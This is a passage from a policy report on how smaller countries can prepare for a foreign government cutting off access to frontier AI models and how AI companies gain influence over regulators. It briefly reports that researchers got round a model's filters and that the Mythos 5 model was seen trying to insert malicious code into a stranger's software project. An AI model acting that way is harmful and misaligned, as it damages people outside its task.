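Companies often warn that strict rules will make them delay products or leave a market, and they have sometimes done so. Google launched its Bard chatbot in more than 180 countries in May 2023 but did not open it to the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer the EU its next models that handled both images and text, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

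Most products still arrive on time. The Centre for the Governance of AI's percentages imply about 41 late or missing releases in the EU over eight years, compared with 26 in Britain. Britain has similar data protection law but no AI Act, so the difference of 15 suggests how much the EU's additional rules might matter. This is only a rough guide, because companies may also delay releases for reasons such as translation or a shortage of computing power.

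The count ends in May 2026, before the Commission could enforce the Act against model makers, so it doesn't measure the effect of enforcement. The few later cases are mixed. OpenAI gave ENISA its newest model within about a week, even though the Commission could by then fine the company. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, but AISI did not get it on time either, and Britain has no comparable law. The White House's request may explain both.

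A delay of a few weeks may also be worthwhile if a company uses it to fix a dangerous flaw. Virkkunen has urged companies to release new models only after successful safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung. But waiting can harm defenders if criminals already have a similar tool.

The objection that companies will leave is stronger for small countries. If a company makes $4 million a year in profit from a country and a new law would cost it $1 million a year in staff and legal fees, it will probably comply. If the law also required a special version of the model costing $5 million, the company would do better to leave. A request for existing safety documents is much less likely to drive a company out than a demand for a national version of its product.

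Foreign governments may also retaliate on a company's behalf. The Next Web notes that the United States increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue, and a country with less trade to bargain with than the EU would find tariffs harder to bear. Before passing a law, a small country should ask its trade ministry what retaliation would cost and the companies what compliance would cost. If companies threaten to leave, it should ask them for evidence, such as the estimated cost of each requirement and whether they already meet it in the EU.

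## Preparing for the company's home government to cut off access

A company's home government can forbid it to supply a host country, whatever the company has promised. Neither a memorandum nor a law like the EU's AI Act changes this. Even an enforceable contract gives limited protection, because suppliers usually insist on a clause that excuses them when a government order prevents delivery.

Before June 2026, few customers had planned for a government to cut off their access. The United States had restricted chip exports for years but had never used export controls to block access to a particular AI model. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said in Birchall's *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (2026) that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea that Washington could cut off access.

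### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong filters for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending software. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington and 10:21 p.m. in London, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to the models for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Within hours, Anthropic had switched both models off worldwide. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

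The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. It had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). An ally's usual contacts at the State and Defense departments therefore had no formal chance to object.

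It is unclear whether the order was lawful. Someone who uses a model over the internet sends questions and gets answers but never receives the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology, and notes that the Commerce Department has classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal framework plausible but notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that the existing rules do not clearly cover such access.

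A host country should not rely on these doubts. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. If the House's bill became law, the main legal objection would probably disappear.

The White House imposed export controls on Anthropic after researchers at Amazon, a large investor in the company, found a way around Fable 5's filters. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. A senior official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

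Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other models could also find. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight weaker models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. About 80 cybersecurity specialists asked the US government to lift the order, arguing that it took good tools away from defenders when Chinese models were only months behind. Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic. Others thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

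Anthropic had an obvious interest in its own test results, but the US government did not publish the evidence that would have let outsiders check them. Which side was right hardly matters to a foreign government, because the dispute was between an American company and American officials, and no customer in London or Tokyo could have prevented the order by behaving differently.

### Britain's request and the return of the models

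The British government spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. An anonymous source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, and Britain did not get one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that US officials indicated they were more likely to relax the order for everyone than for one ally. The EU also had to take its negotiations over Mythos to Washington.

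The models came back in stages, and foreign users of Mythos 5 waited longest.

| Model | Who could use it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 100 organisations approved by Washington | Cleared on 26 June |
| Fable 5 | Users worldwide | 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Britain's AISI | By 25 July, when its tests began |
| Mythos 5 | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | By 10 September |

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, but other countries did not immediately regain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about its foreign partners. The dates for AISI and ENISA, from iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* and Newman, show when each agency had the model, though they may have received it earlier.

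To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also committed to giving US agencies more early access to its models, staff to work alongside their testers, and significant computing power. The US government therefore gained better regulator access. Host countries regained user access to Fable 5 but received no promise about the next model.

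The June order did less damage than a future one might. The Next Web reported that British hospitals and financial firms lost tools they had built into their work, but Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few organisations could have rebuilt an essential service around it that quickly, and most could go back to Opus 4.8. An order covering all of a company's models, including ones ministries had used for years, would be much harder to cope with.

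### US control from July to October

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 models in late June, but at the US government's request it first released them only to customers the government had approved. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary only in a limited sense, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

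On 17 July CNBC reported that Washington was deciding which organisations could use the most powerful new models. Under a programme called Gold Eagle, Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of early partners (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). A White House official denied this and said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026).

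Kessler's testimony that month makes the denial less convincing. He told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the government's voluntary process. A company warned this way may comply without a written order. An informal request can be worse for a foreign customer than an order, because there may be no document to read or challenge.

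Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and released it to approved American organisations on 1 September. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the same week, after AISI had tested it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic's decision looked like one company's choice until 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to let the US government test new models first.

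The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official told Politico that the US government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model", as Stan reported. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access, unless American testers had always finished first. A short American head start would do little harm if AISI still had time to test before release, but Mythos 5.1 launched before AISI had any access.

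Critics thought the policy would weaken safety testing for everyone. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If so, excluding AISI might leave Washington knowing less about its own companies' models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that groups on the left and right had asked the administration to publish its AI security framework. Unless the administration does, foreign governments can't tell what a model must pass before Washington will share it.

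On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By then Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days. The reversal let companies share new models with AISI before release but did not require it, and Washington could change its policy again. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had criticised this volatility in July, after the first reversal.

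### China's draft controls

A country can't escape this problem by buying from China instead. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the commerce ministry expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

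China's draft is almost the opposite of the American order, which in June stopped people abroad from using two models over the internet. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not online use through a website, an app or a programming interface. A ministry could keep using a Chinese chatbot online, but might need Beijing's approval before a Chinese company installed a restricted model in the ministry's own data centre.

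The rules would exempt technology that is already public, including through open-source releases. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process, which Beijing could still use to delay them. The rules are not final, but according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance. A government that wants a Chinese open-weight model as a fallback should therefore download and test a copy now.

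### What a purchaser can prepare

A department should first find out where it uses foreign models. Some uses will be hidden inside other products, such as a payroll system that sends questions to Claude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to check for these indirect uses, and for software that automatically switches to the newest model or keeps sending requests to a suspended one.

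Contracts with more than one supplier are the simplest protection. On 12 June, a ministry that also had an OpenAI contract could have moved its work to OpenAI that night. But two weeks later, OpenAI was limiting its own new models at the US government's request. Two American suppliers therefore protect a country better against trouble at one company than against a decision by the US government. At least one fallback should be outside the control of the main supplier's home government. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, similarly urged countries to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

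A department's contract with its main supplier can also make a cut-off less damaging. The supplier can agree to warn the department of an order from the supplier's government as soon as the law allows, stop charging while the service is down, and let the department retrieve its data for 90 days after the cut-off. It can also promise to keep older models running for a year after a new one arrives. It can't promise to disobey its own government, and the department should be suspicious of a salesperson who suggests it can.

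The department needs its own copies of everything it would use to rebuild the service:

- the original documents, in common file formats
- the prompts, which are the written instructions that tell the model how to do its job
- a set of real questions with correct answers
- any examples used to train or adjust the model

Prompts that work well with one model often work badly with another, so staff should keep a tested version for each fallback. Search systems need extra care because many of them use one supplier's model to turn documents into lists of numbers that another supplier's model can't use. After switching suppliers, the department would have to process all its documents again, which could take days for a large archive.

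An open-weight model on the department's own computers is the strongest fallback. Downloading the model is easy, but the department also needs powerful enough computers, staff who can run them, and safeguards against misuse. Renting computers after a cut-off might not work, since other customers would be trying to do the same.

All these preparations can fail if nobody has practised the switch. The June letter arrived late on a Friday night in Europe, so at least one rehearsal should start at a similarly bad time. A named official should have the authority to order the switch without waiting for a minister. During the rehearsal, staff can measure how long the switch takes, how many test questions the fallback answers correctly, and which jobs they have to do by hand. Greenberg Traurig warns that a replacement model may need its own checks on data handling and sector rules, which the department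 should complete before an emergency.

### Agreements with the home government

Since the home government makes the decision, a host country should also negotiate with it directly. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that when the US Commerce Department partly restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, it listed organisations that no longer needed a licence, and the permission covered their foreign employees too. Before the next dispute, a host country could ask Washington to put its hospitals, electricity grid operator and safety institute on such a list. It could also ask for 30 days to wind down existing services and for a named official to call.

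Allies have made little progress so far. At the G7 summit in June, representatives of several countries raised a "trusted partners" scheme with the US commerce secretary. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reported that the talks were exploratory and that nobody had agreed to anything. The US programme for exporting American AI promises selected participants faster export licence reviews, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Faster reviews could shorten an interruption, but Washington could still refuse the licence.

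The best argument for such an agreement is that Washington wants to sell American AI abroad. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, points out that the June order conflicts with that goal. Customers who fear another cut-off have a reason to buy elsewhere, and Washington would give up little by promising notice. Even so, the US government would almost certainly keep an exception for national security, the reason it gave in June. An agreement would make a sudden cut-off less likely and more embarrassing, but a department would still need a fallback.

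### What local data centres do not solve

A closed model is still subject to its maker's home government when it runs in a data centre on another country's soil. Companies often present such data centres as a way to secure a country's access to AI. They can help by keeping sensitive data in the country, continuing to work when an undersea cable breaks, and giving local users computing power when capacity is short elsewhere.

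The maker or its cloud partner usually controls the model's weights, logins and updates, and an American company has to obey US law wherever its computers are. The export controls could also apply after a model had left the US, so moving Mythos 5 to a data centre in Oslo would not have put it beyond them. The licence requirement that Commerce lifted in its 26 June letter covered exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfer" between users within one foreign country.

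Hiring a European operator would solve only part of the problem. Arno Schäfer, who runs the Finnish cloud company UpCloud, told Birchall that customers now saw digital sovereignty as a matter of business continuity. UpCloud benefits from that view, but his point is reasonable for services the company can run itself. But no European operator can supply Claude if Anthropic isn't allowed to. Most advanced AI data centres also use American chips. Installed chips would normally keep working, but replacements might need a US licence.

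A local data centre is most useful for keeping services running after a cutoff if it has an open-weight model ready to run and local staff who can operate it without outside help. A government negotiating with a foreign company over a new data centre could ask the company to reserve some of the computing power for this purpose.

### How far open-weight models lag

An open-weight fallback will usually be worse than the best closed model. Researchers often measure the gap by how many months ago the best closed models were as good as the best open ones are now. AISI's estimate for hacking skills is four to seven months. Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind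 the best publicly available closed models.

One reason for the difference is that AISI and Epoch AI measured cyber skills, while Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Open models may have caught up faster on the tasks in those benchmarks than on hacking. Another reason is that Raschka compared open models with closed models the public could use, which would leave out those restricted to selected partners, such as Mythos 5.

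Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones can differ and still both be right, even if they use the same test, because the lag changes over time. Suppose a new open model is three months behind when it comes out and the next open model arrives four months later. If closed models keep improving in between, the lag will have grown to seven months by the day before the next release.

The choice of open model also depends on which countries a government trusts. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind. A government that won't use a Chinese model might accept that extra delay, or consider France's Mistral. It can compare the models using the same local tests it runs before buying one.

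Most public services can tolerate a lag of three to seven months. If a benefits office was satisfied with the best closed model available last spring, a good open model will probably suit it now. The lag is riskier for cyber-defence teams, because attackers may be using a better model than theirs. These teams could keep an older closed model from another supplier as well as an open one.

### Whether a standby is worth its cost

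A standby costs money every year, including the years when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance each year of a cut-off lasting 20 days, and that each day would cost public services €2 million. The expected loss per year is:

0.20 × 20 × €2 million = €8 million

Suppose a standby costs €3 million a year and would prevent 70% of the loss. It would save an average of 0.70 × €8 million = €5.6 million a year, leaving the government €2.6 million a year better off.

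The 20% is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because one export order in 2026 says little about how often others will follow. Officials can avoid guessing it exactly by working out the chance at which the standby just pays for itself. A 20-day cut-off would cost €40 million, and the standby would prevent €28 million of that:

€3 million ÷ €28 million ≈ 11%

The standby is therefore worth buying if the government expects a cut-off like this more than about once every nine years. If the chance of a cut-off is 20% each year, the chance of at least one in five years is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

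A 20-day cut-off is close to what happened with Fable 5, which was unavailable for about 19 days. But the daily cost would have been much lower in June, because customers could use Opus 4.8. If an older model from the same company reduced the damage to €500,000 a day, the expected loss would be €2 million a year. The standby would save only €1.4 million of that, so it would not be worth €3 million for that kind of cut-off alone. A government should buy the standby mainly if it fears losing all of a supplier's models at once, or if its services can't work with the older ones.

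The calculation leaves out some benefits. A standby also helps during an ordinary technical failure, and it gives the government more bargaining power when a supplier raises its prices. A cautious government might also pay more than the average saving to avoid a rare but very bad month, as people do when they insure a house.

Officials can measure the 70% themselves with a rehearsal. If it shows that the standby would prevent only 30% of the loss, the expected saving falls to €2.4 million, which is less than the standby costs. The department can then fix what failed and rehearse again, or spend the money on a second supplier.

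## How companies gain influence over a regulator

A fallback model protects a country if a foreign company stops supplying it. While the company is still supplying the country, its staff meet ministers, answer officials' questions and comment on draft rules. Regulators need this contact because the company knows things about its models that nobody else does, but the contact can also lead to regulatory capture. The main theories of capture are based on domestic industries such as railways and finance, so they need some adjusting for a company headquartered abroad.

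### Unequal stakes

George Stigler treated regulation as something an industry acquires. Politicians can offer companies favourable rules in return for money, jobs and votes. Companies tend to prevail over the public because each company has more at stake than any one person does. Engstrom (2013) describes this as the effect of concentrated interests facing diffuse ones.

Suppose a rule on incident reports would cost one company $5 million a year and give 20 million residents protection worth $1 a year each. The country would gain $15 million a year overall. But the company would have reason to spend almost $5 million a year fighting the rule, and no resident would have reason to spend more than $1 a year defending it.

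Stigler wrote mainly about companies that want more regulation because licences can keep out competitors. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues note that later researchers extended his theory to cover rules that are too weak.

A foreign company usually has fewer local jobs and voters behind it than a domestic one. If it threatens to close an office of 30 people, few members of parliament will worry about losing their seats. But it can still promise new jobs, and a minister who hopes for a data centre may listen as closely as one who fears losing a factory. The company may also fight a rule to keep other countries from copying it. If ten other countries were likely to copy a reporting rule that would cost the company $5 million a year in each, defeating it early could save the company $50 million a year in those countries.

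Foreign companies can also complain to their home government. Ten American technology lobby groups made 260 complaints about rules in more than 40 countries in submissions to US trade negotiators, according to a count cited by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank that wants stronger AI regulation. Canada, Brazil and the EU were among the main targets. Some of those rules may be unfair to foreign companies, and a complaint doesn't show that any government gave in. But this pressure reaches a country through its trade ministry, so it would not appear in the regulator's record of meetings.

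### Control of information

In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture," in which a company sends an agency more technical material than the agency's staff can check. Groups with less money cannot keep up with the detail, so the agency hears less from them and relies more on what the company sent. This can happen even if everything the company sends is true.

A company can also gain influence by giving the regulator too little information. Companies' selective release or withholding of information came up in nine of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews with AI policy experts, while information overload came up in only one. Too little information therefore looks like the bigger problem for frontier AI.

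Regulators depend more on a company for information when the company is foreign. An American regulator can hire a former OpenAI engineer or consult a nearby professor who used to work there. Many host countries have no one with that experience, and the company's logs and test results are abroad. Even the European Commission, with its new legal powers, began with the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to hand over, and found them insufficient.

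### Shared outlook and status

The legal scholar James Kwak studied how finance was regulated before the 2008 crisis. He argued that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as similar to themselves, look up to, or know socially. An official influenced this way may sincerely believe that a lenient rule is good for the public.

Foreign companies probably benefit less from national feeling than local ones do. Wei and colleagues report that European lobbyists have appealed to national interests on behalf of local AI companies, and an American company can't easily do the same. Foreign companies can more easily benefit from their status. An employee of an EU think tank told Wei and colleagues that politicians wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". But none of the interviewees thought regulators had come to identify with the AI industry the way Kwak says they did with finance.

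A testing team may be more exposed to this kind of influence than a ministry. Its members often have the same training as the company's researchers, admire their work and may want to join them later. Britain's AISI fits this description, particularly as it hires some experts on short appointments. But its blunt October report on Mythos 5 suggests that people with similar backgrounds can still criticise each other.

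### Weak and strong capture

Moss and Carpenter write that capture "varies in both degree and kind" in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to a book they edited on the subject. They call capture weak when industry influence makes a rule less useful but the public is still better off than with no rule. They call it strong when the public would be better off if the government abolished the rule or replaced the agency.

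Suppose a testing rule has benefits worth 100 and costs of 30. If a company persuades the regulator to drop the hardest tests, the benefits might fall to 50. The rule would still be worth 20 more than it costs, so this is weak capture. If the company also gets the regulator to add paperwork that only large companies can afford, the costs might rise to 60. The country would then be 10 worse off than with no rule.

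Dickinson advises leaving new technology mostly to general law. Abolishing special rules makes sense where capture is strong. Where capture is weak, abolishing them would lose the 20 that the public still gains, and the government would do better to restore the tests.

### What the interviews and lobbying records show

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts about the methods companies were using to influence American policy. Most of the experts were in the United States, three were in EU think tanks, and one was in Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

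| Method | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by promoting a company's own safety policy as the model for regulation | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics, through funding or computing power | 10 |
| Managing what information the government receives | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
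| Influence over the media | 7 |

The numbers reflect what informed outsiders noticed and don't measure how well each method worked. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules than about rules designed to shut out competitors, which only three interviews mentioned. The interviews took place before the EU had its enforcement powers, so they reveal little about how companies behave towards a regulator that can fine them.

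Influence over academics may matter more in a small country, where a few professors may be the regulator's only independent advisers. If those professors depend on a company for computing power, the regulator could lose their independent advice without any contact from the company. Some Australian researchers may come to depend on Anthropic in this way through its A$3 million in credits.

In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. This figure, cited by Wei and colleagues, comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. It is the best figure on officials' meetings, but it does not separate foreign companies from European ones and leaves out informal contact. Comparable figures for other host countries are hard to find, as are figures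 on company staff seconded to governments.

Companies asked for specific changes to the Act. Google wanted the EU to make clear that open-source software was outside the Act's scope, and the final text exempted much of it. The exemption may reflect Google's influence, but many people outside the company also wanted it. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, values open models partly because outsiders can audit them.

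The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also disputed. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) says that industry took part in the drafting, and that successive drafts weakened the code until its protections for human rights were optional. Leicht, by contrast, praised the code's safety chapter. Both could be right, since a company might accept duties on cyberattacks but resist duties on discrimination. Showing capture would require evidence that the companies caused the change and that it harmed the public.

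### Counting influence in the news

Birhane and colleagues also tried to measure how often different kinds of influence appear in the news. They listed 27 mechanisms, looked for them in 100 articles and found 249 instances. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum. The other 75 were a sample of Reuters coverage from around the time of the AI Act negotiations and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

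The two sets gave very different results, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles. The two people reading each article often disagreed. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Some of the mechanisms, such as hyping a product or ignoring copyright law, can be harmful without changing what a regulator does. The list can help officials know what to look for, but the study was not designed to measure how much capture there is.

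One study found ten cases of people moving between government and industry: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. A well-known French example is Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs who became a Mistral adviser and shareholder. Two people interviewed by Wei and colleagues separately mentioned his lobbying for a change to the AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Mistral is French, so the case also shows how a local company can have political connections that a foreign one lacks.

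A foreign company can hire people with government connections. George Osborne, who led OpenAI's talks with the Commission in May, knows how governments work and whom to call, and a small charity could hardly afford someone like him. He left office in 2016, long before governments began regulating frontier AI, so he could not have softened the rules in the hope of a job.

### Who supplies the evidence

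*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether companies dominate the evidence that regulators receive in public. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the method against documents they had labelled by hand.

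Businesses cited less evidence than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. More than half of all commenters cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them, including universities and charities as well as companies, accounted for about 55% of these self-citations.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. This is evidence against the simplest version of Wagner's theory, in which companies overwhelm an agency with references. It is weaker evidence against the version that matters most for frontier AI, in which a company may cite nothing because it is describing tests that only it has run, and regulators may give those tests more weight than ten published papers. The study also could not show whether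 any comment changed a rule, and it did not cover private meetings.

The result may not hold in smaller countries. In the United States, universities and civil society groups submitted hundreds of well-sourced comments. When Canada consulted on Bill C-27, a privacy and AI bill that never passed, industry dominated and the government left out civil society and workers, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. A regulator with few local experts may hear mostly from companies even if it invites everyone to comment.

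### Does talk of danger help the companies?

Some critics think AI companies gain influence by warning about their own products. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council's note on the US export order of June, describes talk of catastrophic risk as part of a strategy that large technology companies started. According to the note, these companies argue that advanced AI is so dangerous that only a few organisations should have it, which lets them justify more control over the technology and its revenue at the expense of competitors and open models.

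The note gives no evidence that the companies planned this. France also has an interest in the argument, because the French company Mistral sells open-weight models and would benefit if governments trusted them more. But OpenAI and Anthropic do have an incentive, because a ban on powerful open-weight models would remove some of their cheapest competition.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) accuses companies of using safety research to avoid binding rules. A company says its tests are rigorous enough to show when a model becomes dangerous, so governments can rely on its voluntary promises. It also says the science of testing is too new to write into law. In 2024, for example, Anthropic cited the immaturity of the science as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" in California. Governments then fund more research on testing, which makes the voluntary system look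 more credible and puts off legislation again.

Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety methods fail. They are right that a public institute can lend credibility to a company's promises, especially if it keeps its results secret. AISI's reports on the July incident show that this need not happen. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) worries more broadly that the "safety" label can give harmful systems "a veneer of safety".

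If the French charge were right and companies talked about danger to get rules that keep out competitors, they should have welcomed California's bill SB 1047, which would have imposed documentation and review on the largest developers. Much of the industry fought it hard, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. That opposition fits Yew and Judge's account better. A company could still want strict limits on open-weight models and voluntary rules for itself, so officials should look at which laws it supports in writing.

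A rule can also protect large companies unintentionally. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold for "frontier" models will cover more and more developers as the technology improves. Some of them will be small companies that can't afford to comply. A regulator can avoid much of this by raising the threshold regularly.

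The main reply to both charges is that a risk can be real even if the companies warning about it profit from the fear, as smoke alarm makers do with fire. The evidence of danger from AI also no longer comes only from the companies. AISI, which has no products to sell, observed Mythos 5 trying to insert malicious code into a stranger's software project.

Some sceptics have also changed their behaviour. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American AI safety institute and complained of regulation imposed "under the guise of national security". Less than a year later, the National Security Agency was using a frontier model to look for flaws in Microsoft products, and Lutnick's department was preparing to review new models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. These officials had not been looking for reasons to agree with the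 companies, although governments can also exaggerate danger because it gives them a reason to take control.

Companies don't always gain from warning about risks. In June 2026, Washington issued an order citing a flaw in Fable 5's filters. Anthropic was losing customers because of the order, so it argued that the flaw was minor. A regulator that discounted every warning and believed every reassurance would be as easy to mislead as one that believed every warning.

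An official can accept that a technology is dangerous without accepting the proposed remedy. For example, an official can agree that a model is good at finding ways into a bank's computers without agreeing that its maker should decide which banks use it first. Even if every warning about the technology were true, the French council's worry about concentrated control would still deserve an answer.

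### How to tell capture from persuasion

A regulator that changes its mind after hearing from a company may simply have learned something. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Carpenter criticises researchers for treating a match between a rule and an industry's wishes as proof of capture. The industry and the public sometimes want the same thing. Carpenter's test asks for evidence on three points:

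- what the public interest was, stated clearly enough for someone to dispute it
- that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
- that the industry deliberately acted to bring about the move, and plausibly caused a good part of it

People disagree about what AI regulation should achieve. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals, including preventing harm, innovation and privacy. Coglianese, in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, argues that whether people see capture depends on their values and on what they think would have happened otherwise. After examining 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, Yackee (2022) adds in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* that those who lose a policy fight may be quicker to call the process captured. An accusation from a disappointed campaign group or a rival company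 is therefore a reason to investigate, but not much evidence of capture in itself.

### A relaxed reporting rule

Suppose a country requires AI companies to report any serious security incident, including near misses, within three days. When the regulator made the rule, it wrote down that the purpose was to warn hospitals and banks in time to protect themselves. They need the warning within a week. There are 12 such incidents a year, and four cause confirmed harm.

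A foreign company tells the regulator that three days is too short for a proper investigation. The regulator could respond in at least two ways.

| New rule | Warnings within a week | Incidents never reported |
|---|---|---|
| A short notice within three days and a full report within 30 | 12 | 0 |
| One report within 30 days, only for confirmed harm | 0, if companies use the full 30 days | 8 |

The first change helps the company without hurting the public. Hospitals get the same warnings, and the full reports may be more accurate. Even if the company proposed every word of the change and saved a lot of money, the change is not capture, because it doesn't meet the second part of Carpenter's test.

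The second change defeats the purpose of the rule. It would also have excluded the July incident with Mythos 5, because AISI found no resulting harm. The regulator could also have checked part of the company's argument. AISI published its own account of that incident about a week after discovering it, which suggests a useful first report doesn't take 30 days.

A regulator can make a bad decision without having been captured. It might have copied a neighbouring country's deadline, or lost the staff who used to read the reports. To show that the company caused the change, an investigator would compare drafts from before and after the regulator met the company, look for the company's wording in the final rule, and check whether anyone else had requested the same change. If the regulator had drafted the 30-day deadline before the company contacted it, the company probably had little influence.

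The emails showing that Australia accepted most of Anthropic's changes to their memorandum are evidence of influence, but they don't establish capture because they don't show that the public lost anything.

A foreign company's intent is harder for a regulator to prove, because the company's internal messages are abroad. If the company told the regulator that early reports were useless while its own engineers relied on early reports from their suppliers, that would be strong evidence of bad faith. But the regulator would probably learn what the engineers did only from a whistleblower or a foreign court case.

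If the investigator found that the company had knowingly misled the regulator into making the second change, it would probably be weak capture, because four late reports a year are still of some use to people studying how models fail. It could become strong capture if hospitals assumed the regulator would warn them and stopped watching for attacks themselves.

Even then, one relaxed deadline would not show that the company had captured the whole agency. Capture usually means a pattern, so the investigator would need to look at the regulator's other decisions, including the ones the company lost.

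## Rules that keep the regulator independent

Proving that a company has captured its regulator means reconstructing years of drafts and meetings, and the weakened rule stays in force in the meantime. It is easier to decide in advance who pays the regulator, who can dismiss its head, who can stop it publishing and where its staff may come from. The closest precedent for overseeing a frontier AI company is a British laboratory that examined equipment from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, at Huawei's expense.

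### The Huawei evaluation centre

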